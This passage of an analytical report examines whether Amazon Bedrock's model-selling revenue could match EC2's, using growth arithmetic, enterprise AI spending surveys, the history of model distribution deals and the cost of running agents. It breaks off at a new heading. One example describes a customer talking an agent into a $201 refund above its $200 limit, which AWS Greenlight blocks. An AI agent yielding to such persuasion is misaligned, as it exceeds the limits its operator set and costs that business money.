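But EC2 also has an AI business. Datadog's *State of Cloud Costs* found in 2024 that machines with GPUs made up an average of 14% of organizations' EC2 computing costs, and Datadog expected that share to rise as organizations moved from experiments to regular use. The most popular GPU machine was also the cheapest. SemiAnalysis's figures for Bedrock's share of AWS's AI run rate leave about $9.5 billion outside Bedrock in the first quarter of 2026 and nearly $12 billion in the second. Most of that is probably rent for accelerators. If so, this part of EC2 grew by about a quarter in three months.

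AI also increases demand for ordinary machines. Brian Olsavsky, Amazon's chief financial officer, said in July that when customers invest in AI, "we see a corresponding increase in core consumption" (Fortune, 2026). Fortune's example was the PGA Tour, which moved its ball-tracking system, media archive and website to AWS about five years ago and has since added AI on Bedrock. Each new use of Bedrock may therefore make EC2 a little larger too.

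Jassy says that about 85% of the world's IT spending still goes to systems on customers' own premises rather than the cloud, and that the proportions will reverse in 10 to 20 years. AWS similarly told the UK's competition regulator in 2025 that less than 15% of IT spending was on cloud services. This does not independently confirm Jassy's figure, and AWS had a reason to present the cloud as a small part of a large market, since the regulator was examining competition between cloud companies.

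If Jassy is right, the cloud's share of technology spending would rise from 15% to 85%, or 5.7-fold. Even if total technology spending stayed flat, cloud spending would grow by 19% a year if the shift took ten years and 9% a year if it took twenty. EC2 could benefit even if AWS lost some of its present share of the cloud market.

### How long catching up would take

Let E and B be the present revenues of EC2 and Bedrock, and e and b their yearly growth rates. After t years, EC2 earns E(1 + e)^t and Bedrock earns B(1 + b)^t. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives:

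t = ln(E/B) / ln((1 + b)/(1 + e))

The top of the fraction measures how far Bedrock is behind EC2, and the bottom measures how quickly Bedrock is catching up. If Bedrock grows no faster than EC2, it never catches up.

With EC2 at $80 billion a year and growing 25% annually, and Bedrock at $15 billion and doubling every year, Bedrock would catch up with EC2 in about 3.6 years. Each service would then be earning about $177 billion a year. If Bedrock grew 50% a year instead, catching up would take 9.2 years, and each service would then be earning about $620 billion a year.

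The next table repeats the calculation with the ranges above. The first column of results uses the smallest estimate of EC2 and the largest of Bedrock, and the last column does the reverse. At 40% growth, EC2 would keep pace with Jassy's forecast for AWS as a whole.

| Yearly growth of Bedrock | Yearly growth of EC2 | EC2 $55bn, Bedrock $22bn | EC2 $80bn, Bedrock $15bn | EC2 $99bn, Bedrock $9bn |
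|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 1.8 years | 3.3 years | 4.7 years |
| 100% | 25% | 1.9 years | 3.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 100% | 40% | 2.6 years | 4.7 years | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 20% | 4.1 years | 7.5 years | 10.7 years |
| 50% | 25% | 5.0 years | 9.2 years | 13.2 years |
| 50% | 40% | 13.3 years | 24.3 years | 34.8 years |

How soon Bedrock catches up with EC2 depends more on growth rates than on starting sizes. If Bedrock doubles every year, it catches up within seven years even on the least favorable estimates. On the narrow accounting, with Bedrock at $5 billion and EC2 at $80 billion and growing 25% a year, at that pace Bedrock would catch up in 5.9 years. If Bedrock instead grows 50% a year while EC2 grows 40%, catching up takes more than a decade even on the most favorable estimates.

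If Jassy meant only EC2's present size, Bedrock would have to grow from $15 billion to $80 billion. That would take 2.4 years if it doubled every year, or 4.1 years if it grew 50% a year.

Constant growth is a simplification that probably makes Bedrock's prospects look too strong, because growth rates usually fall as a business gets larger. Suppose Bedrock grows by 100% in the first year, then by 75%, 50%, 40% and 30%, and by 25% a year from then on, while EC2 grows by 25% a year throughout. After five years, Bedrock's revenue has grown more than ninefold to $143 billion, while EC2's has reached $244 billion. Both then grow at the same rate, so Bedrock stays at 59% of EC2's size.

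The formula also treats the two growth rates as independent, though Olsavsky's remark suggests they are linked. If every extra dollar of Bedrock revenue brought in 25 cents of extra EC2 revenue, on top of EC2's own 25% growth, and Bedrock doubled every year, it would catch up in about 4.1 years instead of 3.6. If every extra dollar of Bedrock revenue brought in a full dollar of extra EC2 revenue, Bedrock could never catch up, however fast it grew.

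### The forecasts for AWS as a whole

AWS revenue rose 8.9%, or $3.8 billion, from the second quarter to the third, the latest. Four such quarters in a row would compound to about 41% growth, roughly in line with Jassy's forecast of more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. But revenue had risen by $4.6 billion in the second quarter, so quarter-over-quarter growth slowed even though year-over-year growth sped up.

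If AWS revenue grows by another 9% or so in the fourth quarter, it will total about $176 billion for 2026. Growth of 40% a year would then add $70 billion in 2027 and almost $100 billion in 2028.

These forecasts also constrain the combined growth of Bedrock and EC2. On the working figures, AWS's other services have a run rate of $89 billion, which would reach $139 billion in two years if it grew by 25% a year. AWS's total run rate, growing at 40% a year, would reach $361 billion in the same period, so Bedrock and EC2 together would have to grow from $95 billion to $222 billion. If EC2 also grows by 25% a year, Bedrock has to grow by about 154% a year, and at those rates it would overtake EC2 in under two and a half years. If Bedrock instead doubles each year, EC2 has to grow by 42% a year, and Bedrock would take nearly five years to catch up.

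AWS's contracts with AI laboratories make fast growth at EC2 plausible. Amazon put OpenAI's commitment at over $100 billion, and laboratories that train and run their own models mostly need to rent machines. If rentals like these produce much of the 40% growth, AWS could meet its forecast, but Bedrock would have to grow even more to match EC2.

Jassy's longer-term forecast for AWS has risen quickly. In staff-meeting comments that Reuters reviewed, he said he had for years expected AWS to reach about $300 billion in annual revenue in ten years, and now thought it could at least double that (*Amazon CEO sees AI doubling prior AWS sales projections to $600 billion*). On the July call, Jassy said AWS had the potential to reach $1 trillion, as the venture investor Tunguz noted. In October he said that was five to ten years away. Bishop (2026) reported in GeekWire's *Andy Jassy's prediction* that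 Jassy expected the same of Amazon's stores business. No company has ever had a business that large, and Jassy was more careful in Amazon's written results, saying only that it "may" have two.

From $184 billion, AWS would need to grow by about 40% a year to reach $1 trillion in five years, the short end of Jassy's range. To reach it in ten years, the long end, AWS would need to grow by only 18% a year, which is less than half its present rate. If AWS grows by 40% in each of the next two years, it would then need three more years at that rate to meet the five-year date, but less than 14% a year to meet the ten-year date.

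AWS could reach $1 trillion without Bedrock becoming as large as EC2. But if each service brought in 35% of that total, or $350 billion, EC2 would have to grow by 34% a year to get there in five years, or 16% a year to get there in ten. Bedrock, starting from $15 billion, would have to grow by 88% a year over five years, or 37% a year over ten.

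## Whether customers will use many models and buy them through Bedrock

Jassy's case for Bedrock assumes that most customers will use several models and will want to buy them from one seller that already holds their data and enforces their security rules. Both assumptions must be true, because a company that uses five models could still buy them from five sellers.

### Six to eight comparable models

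On the October call, Jassy predicted that six to eight models could handle at least 95% of workloads within two to three years, Millward reported. Different models would stand out in reasoning, coding, visual tasks, speed and cost. Jassy expected most customers to use several models, and many to use several in the same application. In July, he had spoken of "at least half a dozen" comparable models within the next few years.

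Even if that happens, customers won't necessarily use several models. If one model already handles 95% of a company's work, a second can handle at most the remaining 5%. The company would need another reason to add one, such as a lower price for simple tasks, faster answers, or a backup supplier during outages.

Some models from four makers already score within about seven percentage points of each other on coding tasks that Databricks, which sells data and AI software, takes from its own engineers' work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4.1 and GLM 5.3, two Chinese open-weight models, completed 93.1% of the tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each completed 89.1%. Claude Fable 5.1 led with 96%, according to Le Fil IA's *En entreprise, la fidélité aux modèles d’IA ne dure que quelques semaines* (2026), an article written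 by AI agents. But the tests covered one kind of work at one company, and the models may do less well on the work of a bank or a hospital.

Jassy supported the forecast with an analogy to TensorFlow and PyTorch, two libraries of code for building and training AI models. Google released TensorFlow in 2015, and people expected it to dominate. PyTorch, which came from Facebook, is now much bigger, Jassy said. This history supports his point that an early leader may not last, but it is a poor precedent for six to eight models sharing a market, because TensorFlow gave way to another dominant tool.

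Frameworks also differ from models in ways that matter to Bedrock. TensorFlow and PyTorch are free, so nobody could build a large business by selling a choice between them. A framework becomes more useful as more people adopt it, because researchers publish code that runs on the popular one. This effect is weaker for models, since an instruction in plain English works at least roughly on any of them. That is a reason to expect more models than frameworks to survive, though Jassy doesn't seem to have made this argument. The analogy is a better argument for being a neutral seller, because AWS customers could run either framework on EC2 and AWS did not have to guess which would win.

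### How many models companies use

Databricks has the largest sample. It publishes anonymized figures from more than 10,000 organizations that reach models through its Unity Gateway software. In July 2026, 64% of them had used only one model provider, Le Monde Informatique reported. By 2 November, the share had fallen to 28%.

Much of the fall may come from how Databricks counts providers. It includes every provider a company has used since 20 July, even once, so a company's count can rise but never fall. If each company with one provider had a constant one-in-twenty chance each week of trying another, the single-provider share would drop from 64% to 30% over 15 weeks without any change in behavior. Most of these companies have evidently tried at least two providers, but they may not use more than one regularly. Databricks also sells the gateway, which makes it easy to use several models,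 so its customers are probably more interested in doing so than most companies are.

F5, which sells software for managing and securing network traffic, found that organizations use seven models on average and that 52% link several together, according to International Business Times' *The AI World Keeps Shifting* (2026). Marshall's *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (2026) describes one such case, Adobe's marketing agent, which uses a cheap model to select the relevant background information and then sends the prompt to a larger model. This fits Jassy's prediction of several models in one application. But several of an organization's models may come from the same maker. Anthropic and OpenAI each sell both small and large models, so a company could build something similar with a single supplier, without needing Bedrock's wider choice.

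Replacing a model is harder than trying a new one. In October 2026, VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveyed people who work on AI for companies with at least 100 employees. About 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working application during the past year. Of those, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and only 13% found the change almost effortless. Forty-five percent either had to rework the application after performance dropped or went back to the old model.

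Marshall also interviewed companies about why this happens. Engineers write prompts and tools to suit one model, and the next one may respond to them differently. Some companies also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, and have to repeat that work when they replace it. PayPal decided to do less fine-tuning partly for that reason. Ben Kus, the chief technology officer of the file-storage company Box, said that the software around a model now affects results more than the choice among the leading models.

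Bedrock helps with only part of this work. If the insurer from the earlier examples changed models, AWS could offer the new one under the same permissions and on the same bill, but the insurer's engineers would still have to check that the summaries were good. The harder that check is, the longer the insurer is likely to stay with one model. But it might choose a different model for each new application, and then it would use several without ever replacing one.

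### Where the spending goes

Spending is much more concentrated than the counts of models suggest. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* estimates how companies divide their spending on APIs, the interfaces through which their software sends requests to models. Bedrock mainly competes for this spending. For the report, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 decision-makers at American companies in September 2026, according to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*.

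| Model maker | Share of API spending, 2025 | Share of API spending, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |
| All others | 12% | 5% |

Anthropic and OpenAI together received 86% of the spending, up from 67% a year earlier. Economists often square each supplier's share, add the squares and divide 1 by the total to find how many equal-sized suppliers would give the same concentration. By this measure, the market went from about 3.5 suppliers to about 2.5 in a year. Spending has become more concentrated, though that doesn't rule out six to eight comparable models by 2029.

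Menlo Ventures is an investor in Anthropic, so it has an interest in a survey that puts Anthropic first. A smaller survey, VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), instead found that 68% of companies with AI in regular use had Google Cloud, Google's Gemini models or both, while 41% used OpenAI. The whole survey had only 102 respondents. Both surveys could be right, because VentureBeat counted users rather than dollars, and a company can rent ordinary computers from Google Cloud without using Gemini.

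Open-weight models add variety but little revenue. Menlo Ventures found that they handled 19% of companies' usage, up from 11% a year earlier, but received only 4% of spending. 岳 gives their average price as $0.13 per million tokens, compared with about $0.70 for closed models. At those prices, 19% of tokens would bring in about 4% of spending, which matches Menlo's figure. At Databricks, open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in early November, though this covers only models that Databricks hosts itself. Customers could run a large and growing share of their tokens through open-weight models on Bedrock without doing much to help it catch up with EC2.

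The speed at which customers' preferences change is better evidence for Jassy's argument. According to Le Fil IA, Claude Opus 5.5 went from 7.2% to 38% of the closed-model tokens on Databricks' gateway in six weeks, while Fable 5.1 fell from 5.5% to 0.6%. Price alone does not explain this. On the coding test, Opus 5.5 cost less per task than Fable 5.1 ($1.62 compared with $7.47), but about 32 times as much as GPT-6 Luna, which had the same pass rate as Opus 5.5.

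A customer who moved from Fable to Opus was still buying from Anthropic. But OpenAI had gained ground earlier in the autumn with its GPT-6 models, before Opus 5.5 put Anthropic ahead again. If the two companies keep overtaking each other every few months, a customer has a reason to buy from a seller that offers both, even if it uses only one at a time. Two strong makers might therefore be enough for Bedrock to do well, but it would be in trouble if one pulled permanently ahead.

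For Bedrock to match EC2, the market also has to grow. Menlo Ventures estimates that companies worldwide were spending $177 billion a year on using AI by September 2026, including $77 billion on finished applications such as coding assistants. That leaves about $100 billion for models bought through APIs and other infrastructure. If Bedrock were as large as the $80 billion working figure for EC2, it would account for about four-fifths of that. However, Menlo's total grew 5.4-fold in a year, so the market's current size may soon be a poor guide to how large Bedrock could become.

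### How the leading models reached Bedrock

Bedrock included Anthropic's Claude when AWS announced the service in April 2023, and Claude became its main attraction. SemiAnalysis estimates that at least 80% to 90% of Bedrock's customers use Anthropic's models, which suggests that, until recently, many people came to AWS's large catalogue for one company's products.

OpenAI's closed models, including those behind ChatGPT, were missing from Bedrock because of OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which first invested in the company in 2019. AWS could offer OpenAI's open-weight models, and OpenAI was among the makers of the more than 20 models that Amazon reported adding to Bedrock in its results for the fourth quarter of 2025.

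The restrictions ended in stages. In October 2025, Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could run some products on other clouds, but only products that customers did not reach through an API, according to a timeline on index.vn. Bedrock sells models through an API, so it did not benefit from this change. In February 2026, Amazon announced an investment in OpenAI, on conditions that included exclusive rights for AWS to some OpenAI technology for agents. Microsoft disputed the exclusivity, and in March the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action.

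On 27 April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft announced a new agreement that let OpenAI sell all its products on any cloud (Ars Technica, *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, 2026). Microsoft kept its license to OpenAI's technology until 2032, but the license was no longer exclusive. OpenAI stated that its products would still ship first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, unless Microsoft could not and chose not to support the capabilities they needed.

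Amazon announced OpenAI's models for Bedrock the next day. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, became generally available on 1 June, according to AWS's *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026), and GPT-5.6 followed. The additions Amazon listed in October included GPT-6 Astra and three other GPT-6 models, two OpenAI models for cybersecurity, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Amazon also added Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3.

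The October list does not include Gemini, Google's main closed model, though Bedrock does offer Gemma. Jassy said in July that Bedrock would have all of the comparable models he expected. To include Gemini, Google would have to let a rival sell one of the main attractions of Google's cloud. For now, a company that wanted to switch freely between Claude, GPT and Gemini would probably need a second seller.

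On 1 December, OpenAI (2026) announced that in less than six months on Bedrock, its models had grown faster than any other provider's. This is weak evidence of large sales, because OpenAI gave no amounts and sales that start from nothing grow quickly in percentage terms. OpenAI is also paying to attract some customers, with up to $25 million in AWS credits for its cybersecurity models, or $50,000 for each eligible customer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026). That is too little to affect Bedrock's total much. More importantly, OpenAI's customers on Bedrock could already have bought GPT from OpenAI or Microsoft, and some chose AWS as soon as they had the option.

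### Amazon's own models

Amazon also makes its own models, but has so far had less success with them than with selling other companies' models. Its Nova models never caught up with the best. *亚马逊亮眼业绩背后* (李, 2026), an article for the Chinese news agency Cailian Press, reported that by July 2026 Amazon was winding down most of the Nova line and moving resources to a new project. Jassy said at the time that Amazon and AWS could still build a very large and successful business without a frontier model (one of the most capable available).

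Jassy still wants Amazon to have a competitive model of its own. On the July call, he argued that it would give Amazon more control over costs, speed and which features to develop first, Millward reported. He also said that a competitor focused on low prices would help keep models affordable for AWS customers. He expected there to be half a dozen comparable models and said "one of them will be ours." Amazon also has reason to use its own models in its products. Its voice assistant, Alexa, had reportedly begun to rely less on Anthropic's models and more on Amazon's to save money.

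Amazon announced its latest model, Ergo, at re:Invent, AWS's annual conference, in early December 2026. *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) describes it as an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion parameters, built for software engineering and agents. Amazon reported that Ergo came first or second on several internal and public benchmarks and ran twice as fast as comparable models. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said it keeps Amazon "in the model game" but "doesn't leapfrog anyone."

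Ergo may be more useful to Bedrock as an alternative to Chinese open-weight models. Menlo found that Chinese developers received 89% of American companies' spending on open models. Moonshot AI's Kimi received 61%, while Meta's Llama, the most popular American family, received 7%. Some companies would prefer an American model if it were good enough. AWS also should not have to share Ergo's revenue with an outside developer.

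But little money is available, because open-weight models receive only 4% of API spending. Customers can also download Ergo and run it on EC2 or another company's machines. Bezos, Amazon's founder, encouraged people to fine-tune it and build it into their own products. A popular Ergo could therefore help AWS without helping Bedrock catch up with EC2. If Amazon wants a model that customers can get only through Bedrock, it will have to keep the parameters private.

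### Other ways to buy the same models

The insurer could get its claim letters summarized in several other ways, and its choice affects which part of AWS, if any, receives the money.

| Where the insurer buys | Where AWS's revenue would probably appear |
|---|---|
| Bedrock | Bedrock |
| Anthropic or OpenAI directly | Nothing from the insurer, but possibly EC2 rent from the model maker |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, through AWS Marketplace | Marketplace fees |
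| Google's or Microsoft's cloud | Nothing from the insurer |
| A routing service | Bedrock, if the service forwards the request there |
| An open-weight model on machines rented from AWS | EC2 |

Customers can buy from one seller with one contract, as Jassy expects them to, without buying through Bedrock. AWS Marketplace is an online store where other companies sell software to AWS customers. In November 2026, OpenAI made it easier to buy ChatGPT Enterprise, its chatbot for large companies, through the store. The insurer's employees might then paste letters into ChatGPT instead of waiting for the company to build something with Bedrock.

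Rival clouds sell many of the same models. Google added OpenAI's models in October 2026, which put them on all three of the largest American clouds, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026). Google also offers Claude and its own Gemini models. Adding OpenAI's models to Bedrock filled a gap in AWS's catalogue but gave AWS an advantage over Google for only a few months.

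Google's cloud is also growing much faster than AWS. Its sales rose 103% in the latest results, according to the headline of another CRN report that Millward's article links to, while AWS's rose 39.3%. Google Cloud also added more revenue, although AWS is larger. It already had sales of about $15 billion in the third quarter of 2025, so doubling them added more than the $13 billion by which AWS's quarterly sales grew. Not all of this comes from selling models, since Google Cloud's revenue also includes office software and the headline mentions "extraordinary demand" for its AI chips. Still, companies are clearly increasing their AI spending on Google's cloud as well as on AWS.

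In VentureBeat's September survey, 62 companies named the AI computing platforms they were considering for the next 12 months. 19% named AWS, 31% Google Cloud, 31% Oracle's cloud, 29% OpenAI and 10% Anthropic, so many were considering platforms other than AWS. The sample is small, and some companies may have left AWS out because they already use it.

Routing services compete with Bedrock more directly. OpenRouter, for example, gives developers access to hundreds of models from many companies through one service. Agents alone use 130.9 trillion tokens a week on it, according to Menlo Ventures, which also invests in OpenRouter. Other companies sell gateways that choose a model for each request. Varun Talwar, a co-founder of the gateway company Tetrate, told VentureBeat that some customers no longer care which model they get.

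A gateway can include Bedrock among the places it sends requests. But a customer who can change models with one line of code can often change sellers the same way. If the same version of Claude is available from AWS, Google and Anthropic, the gateway could send each request to whichever is cheapest or has spare capacity. AWS might still win many of those requests, but it would have to keep competing for them.

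### Bedrock or the model maker

A company already on AWS has strong practical reasons to choose Bedrock. OpenAI argued that selling through AWS removes one of the biggest barriers to adoption, because customers can use their existing arrangements for security, compliance, purchasing and billing. The insurer may have spent months agreeing on how AWS handles its claims data. If it bought directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, it would have to review another supplier and perhaps move the letters to a new system.

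Existing AWS contracts can also give customers a reason to buy models through Bedrock. Amazon (2026) announced that OpenAI's models cost the same on Bedrock as from OpenAI, and that spending on them counts toward what a customer has already promised to spend with AWS. Suppose the insurer has promised to spend $10 million this year but needs only $9 million of ordinary cloud services. It has to pay the last $1 million anyway. If it spends that money on GPT through Bedrock, the models add nothing to its costs, while buying them from OpenAI would cost another $1 million.

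This advantage disappears once the insurer has met its commitment, though it may return if the insurer signs a larger one. It also helps Bedrock more than it helps AWS, because AWS would have received the $1 million anyway and now counts it as Bedrock revenue.

Anthropic's sales are the best evidence that customers find such reasons persuasive. Customers could have bought directly from Anthropic, but sales through the clouds stayed at nearly half of its revenue as that revenue grew rapidly. The figures combine several clouds, so Bedrock's share could have fallen while their combined share held steady.

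Buying directly from a model's developer also has advantages, such as earlier access to new features. AWS launched built-in web search for OpenAI's models in the third quarter of 2026, at least a month after the first of those models became generally available on Bedrock. On 1 December, OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Cyber as coming soon to Bedrock. Because OpenAI has agreed to ship its products first on Azure, AWS customers may regularly have to wait. A short delay would hardly matter to the insurer, but it could matter to a company that sells a coding assistant and competes on having the newest model.

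Model makers also have a reason to win customers away from the clouds. If Anthropic pays an average of 16 cents per dollar for distribution, it could offer a large customer up to 16% off for buying directly and keep as much as it would from a sale through a cloud, before the cost of finding and supporting that customer. The clouds' share of Anthropic's sales has held steady, which suggests that Anthropic has not offered such discounts on a large scale or that customers have not been very interested.

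Model makers can also keep customers through other products. In August 2026, VentureBeat asked companies to name the main platform on which they build agents. Of the 162 that named one, 33% chose OpenAI's, 24% Google's and 11% Anthropic's (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). That leaves at most 32% for AWS and everyone else. A company that has built its agents with OpenAI's tools may find it simplest to buy its models from OpenAI too. AWS sells Ergo and its Kiro coding agent in competition with the companies whose models it offers.

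The customers who spend the most may also be the hardest for Bedrock to win. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, studies AI spending among the American businesses that use it. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) found that about 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic, and many of those businesses are venture-backed start-ups. The top 1% spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, compared with $16.32 for the median business.

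A start-up that spends $10,200 per employee each month spends enough to justify negotiating directly with Anthropic, and it probably has the engineers to use several sellers or run its own machines. It is also less likely than an old insurer to have large AWS commitments or years of data there. Bedrock's natural customers are established companies, and their spending on it is growing quickly, as the nearly sevenfold rise among the Fortune 500 shows. But they would have to spend far more on models than most businesses do now to make Bedrock as large as EC2.

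## Agents and the computing they use

Agents are the most likely reason companies would spend that much more on models. A chatbot typically calls a model once for each question, while an agent may call one dozens of times to finish a task. But agents also need ordinary computing, and some of the money for that goes to EC2.

### Why an agent uses so many tokens

A model can only produce text or other data, so developers put it inside a program, often called a harness, that carries out the actions the model requests. Suppose the insurer wants an agent to prepare a decision on each claim. The harness sends the model the claim letter, some instructions and a list of available tools. The model produces a request for the customer's policy. The harness fetches the policy from a database, adds it to the record of the task and calls the model again. Later steps might look up past claims, search for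 the price of a repair and run a short script to calculate the payment.

The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness must send the whole record each time. If the record starts at 2,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 at each step, the second call sends 4,000 tokens and the third sends 6,000. Over n steps, the total input is 2,000 × n(n + 1)/2 tokens. A 20-step task therefore uses 420,000 input tokens, although the record never exceeds 40,000. A 40-step task uses 1.64 million, almost four times as many.

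Claude Opus 5 is a reasonable model for pricing this task because AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* list it as the default in AgentCore's ready-made harness in AWS's commercial regions. A reseller's price list, LLM Gateway's *Claude Opus 5*, lists the Bedrock price as $5.50 per million input tokens and $27.50 per million output tokens. Writing text to a five-minute cache costs $6.875 per million tokens, and reading it back costs $0.55. The table assumes that the model writes 500 tokens at each step and that the tools produce the rest of the new text.

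| Item | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Input at the ordinary price | 420,000 tokens, $2.310 | None |
| Input read from the cache | None | 380,000 tokens, $0.209 |
| Input written to the cache | None | 40,000 tokens, $0.275 |
| Output | 10,000 tokens, $0.275 | 10,000 tokens, $0.275 |
| Total | $2.585 | $0.759 |

Caching cuts the bill by 71%. It suits agents because each call repeats everything in the previous one and adds only a little. AgentCore's harness turns caching on automatically for models that support it. But if the agent waited more than five minutes for a tool just before its last step, the cache would expire and Bedrock would process 38,000 tokens again, which would add about 24 cents. The insurer could pay for a one-hour cache instead, which would add about 17 cents to the whole task.

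A single chat reply with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens would cost about 2.5 cents. The claims agent uses 172 times as many tokens and, with caching, costs about 31 times as much. Morph, which sells to developers of coding agents, gives a lower figure in *Anthropic API Pricing* (2026), where it says coding agents use 10 to 50 times as many tokens as chat. In this example, tasks of roughly five to ten steps would use that many.

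Cached tokens have also become cheaper. Anthropic normally charges a tenth of the input price to read them, but only a twentieth on Claude Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2, which both come to $0.20 per million tokens. At that price, the 380,000 tokens the claims agent rereads would cost less than 8 cents. If Amazon includes cached tokens in Bedrock's token volume, agents could account for much of the 17-fold rise while adding far less to revenue.

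Better harnesses reduce the bill further. AgentCore's harness can summarize a record that is too long for the model, store bulky material elsewhere, and give part of the work to a second agent. If two agents each did ten of the 20 steps, each starting from a fresh 2,000-token record, they would use 220,000 input tokens in total instead of 420,000. Amazon reports that Strands harness, its free, open-source version, lowers the cost of agent tasks by 32% compared with other harnesses running the same leading models. If that is right, customers who switch to it would have to run about 47% more tasks to spend as much as before.

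### Where the rest of the work runs

An agent's harness, database queries and code run outside the model, mostly on ordinary processors rather than accelerators. In a speech at re:Invent in December 2026, Garman said that AWS's own Graviton processor had turned out to be "a fantastic option for agents" (Albertson, 2026, *Agents at the center*). He also said that the hardware beneath agents is not new, although their architecture may be.

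AWS charges for much of this work through AgentCore. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Pricing* gives the example of a customer-support agent that makes ten model calls in a ten-minute session. The session uses 0.67 cents' worth of processor time and memory, excluding the model. The cost is low because the agent spends 90% of the session waiting for the model, a tool or the customer, and AWS doesn't charge for idle processor time.

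Doubling the cost in that example gives a rough estimate for running the 20-step claims agent. The next table lists AWS's prices for the tools the agent might use.

| Item | Cost per claim |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, with caching | 75.9 cents |
| Running the agent for 20 minutes | 1.3 cents |
| Two web searches | 1.4 cents |
| One two-minute run of code | 0.4 cents |
| 20 tool calls, with a permission check on each | 0.06 cents |
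| Total | About 79 cents |

The model takes 96% of the money. The other 4% also goes to Bedrock if Amazon counts AgentCore as part of it.

The table leaves out database and storage, core services that the insurer already pays for. A few more queries might cost it nothing, but thousands of agents could force it to rent a larger machine. In Furrier's (2026) interview, *AWS CEO Matt Garman reveals the next cloud platform shift*, Garman called agents "the super users of the cloud today." Furrier explains that a human analyst usually runs one query and studies the result before choosing the next, while an agent can run hundreds or thousands at once.

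Coding agents need more computing of their own. In another of AWS's examples, three agents write, review and test code together for three hours on an EC2 machine with eight virtual processors and no accelerator. The machine costs 86.7 cents, and AgentCore adds a management fee of 12%, or 10.4 cents. AWS bills the machine at the customer's EC2 rates, so the 86.7 cents is clearly EC2 revenue. AWS added the option of running agents on EC2 machines in August 2026, and sessions can last up to 14 days, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

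AWS's example leaves out the cost of the model, which could vary widely. The table below adds the cost of either three or ten tasks the size of the insurer's claim. It also includes Amazon's Ergo, which costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, according to the Chinese trade press article *当 Agent 成为云端“头号客户”， AWS全栈向智能体原生涅槃* (CBINEWS, 2026).

| Model use during the three hours | Cost of the model | EC2's share of the whole bill |
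|---|---|---|
| Three tasks, Claude Opus 5 with caching | $2.28 | 27% |
| Ten tasks, Claude Opus 5 with caching | $7.59 | 10% |
| Three tasks, Ergo without caching | $1.35 | 37% |
| Ten tasks, Ergo without caching | $4.50 | 16% |

On these estimates, most of the money spent on agents goes to models. EC2's share is larger for agents that spend a long time building and testing software, and it rises as tokens get cheaper.

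Customers' choice of tools also affects the split. When an agent writes code, they can run it in AgentCore or in a version of Lambda, a core service, that AWS recommends for this purpose. Since the autumn, according to the AWS blog, they have also been able to give an agent access to Step Functions, which coordinates more than 220 AWS services. An agent could then start a process that the insurer built years ago, and AWS would charge for each service in that process as usual.

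### What AWS sells for agents

Strands is AWS's open-source software for building agents. Developers can start its harness with one line of code and run it on their own computers, on AgentCore or with another provider. AWS has previewed Strands Box, which limits what an agent can do and which systems it can reach. Strands may attract developers to AWS, but it does little to keep them there because it also works outside AWS.

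AgentCore is the paid service for running agents a company has built. It works with any framework and any model, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore expands to two new regions* (2026). The insurer could therefore run its agent on AgentCore and buy GPT directly from OpenAI. Bedrock's revenue would then be about 3 cents per claim instead of 79.

AWS offers managed products that use the model makers' own technology for customers who don't want to assemble an agent themselves. In the third quarter, Amazon opened a public preview of Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI. On 2 December, Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (2026) announced a preview of Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock, which combines Anthropic's harness with AWS's security and controls.

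Many companies build agents with OpenAI's tools and may buy their models from OpenAI too, which is one of Bedrock's weaknesses. With these products, those companies can now use OpenAI's or Anthropic's agent technology without leaving AWS. Both products are still in preview, so they probably contribute little revenue yet.

Most of the agent products at re:Invent dealt with trust. Garman told the audience that companies will use agents only for small tasks if they cannot trust them. CBINEWS reported that many companies let agents answer customers' questions but would not let them issue refunds or change settings on live systems.

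AWS Greenlight is meant to make such actions safer. A company describes a rule in ordinary language, and Greenlight translates it into formal logic and checks the agent's actions against it. In CBINEWS's example, a customer persuades an agent to approve a $201 refund when the limit is $200, but Greenlight blocks the refund before it reaches the payment system. AWS describes this as mathematical proof that an agent stays within its limits. The proof covers only the rules the company has written, so the agent could still pay a $150 refund to someone who should get nothing.

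AWS also announced IAM for Agents, which gives each agent its own identity and logs its actions, and AWS Context, a free service that helps agents understand a company's data. For example, Context can record that the finance and sales departments define a valid order differently. It works with data catalogues from other companies, including Snowflake and Databricks. According to Amazon's *2026 AWS re:Invent News Brief* (2026), AWS's analytics services will use DuckDB, a fast open-source database engine, to make agents' queries cheaper.

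AWS probably won't earn much from the controls themselves. It charges only $12.50 for half a million permission checks in AgentCore, for instance. The controls could matter more if they make companies willing to give agents longer and more valuable tasks, which would use many more tokens.

### How many companies use agents

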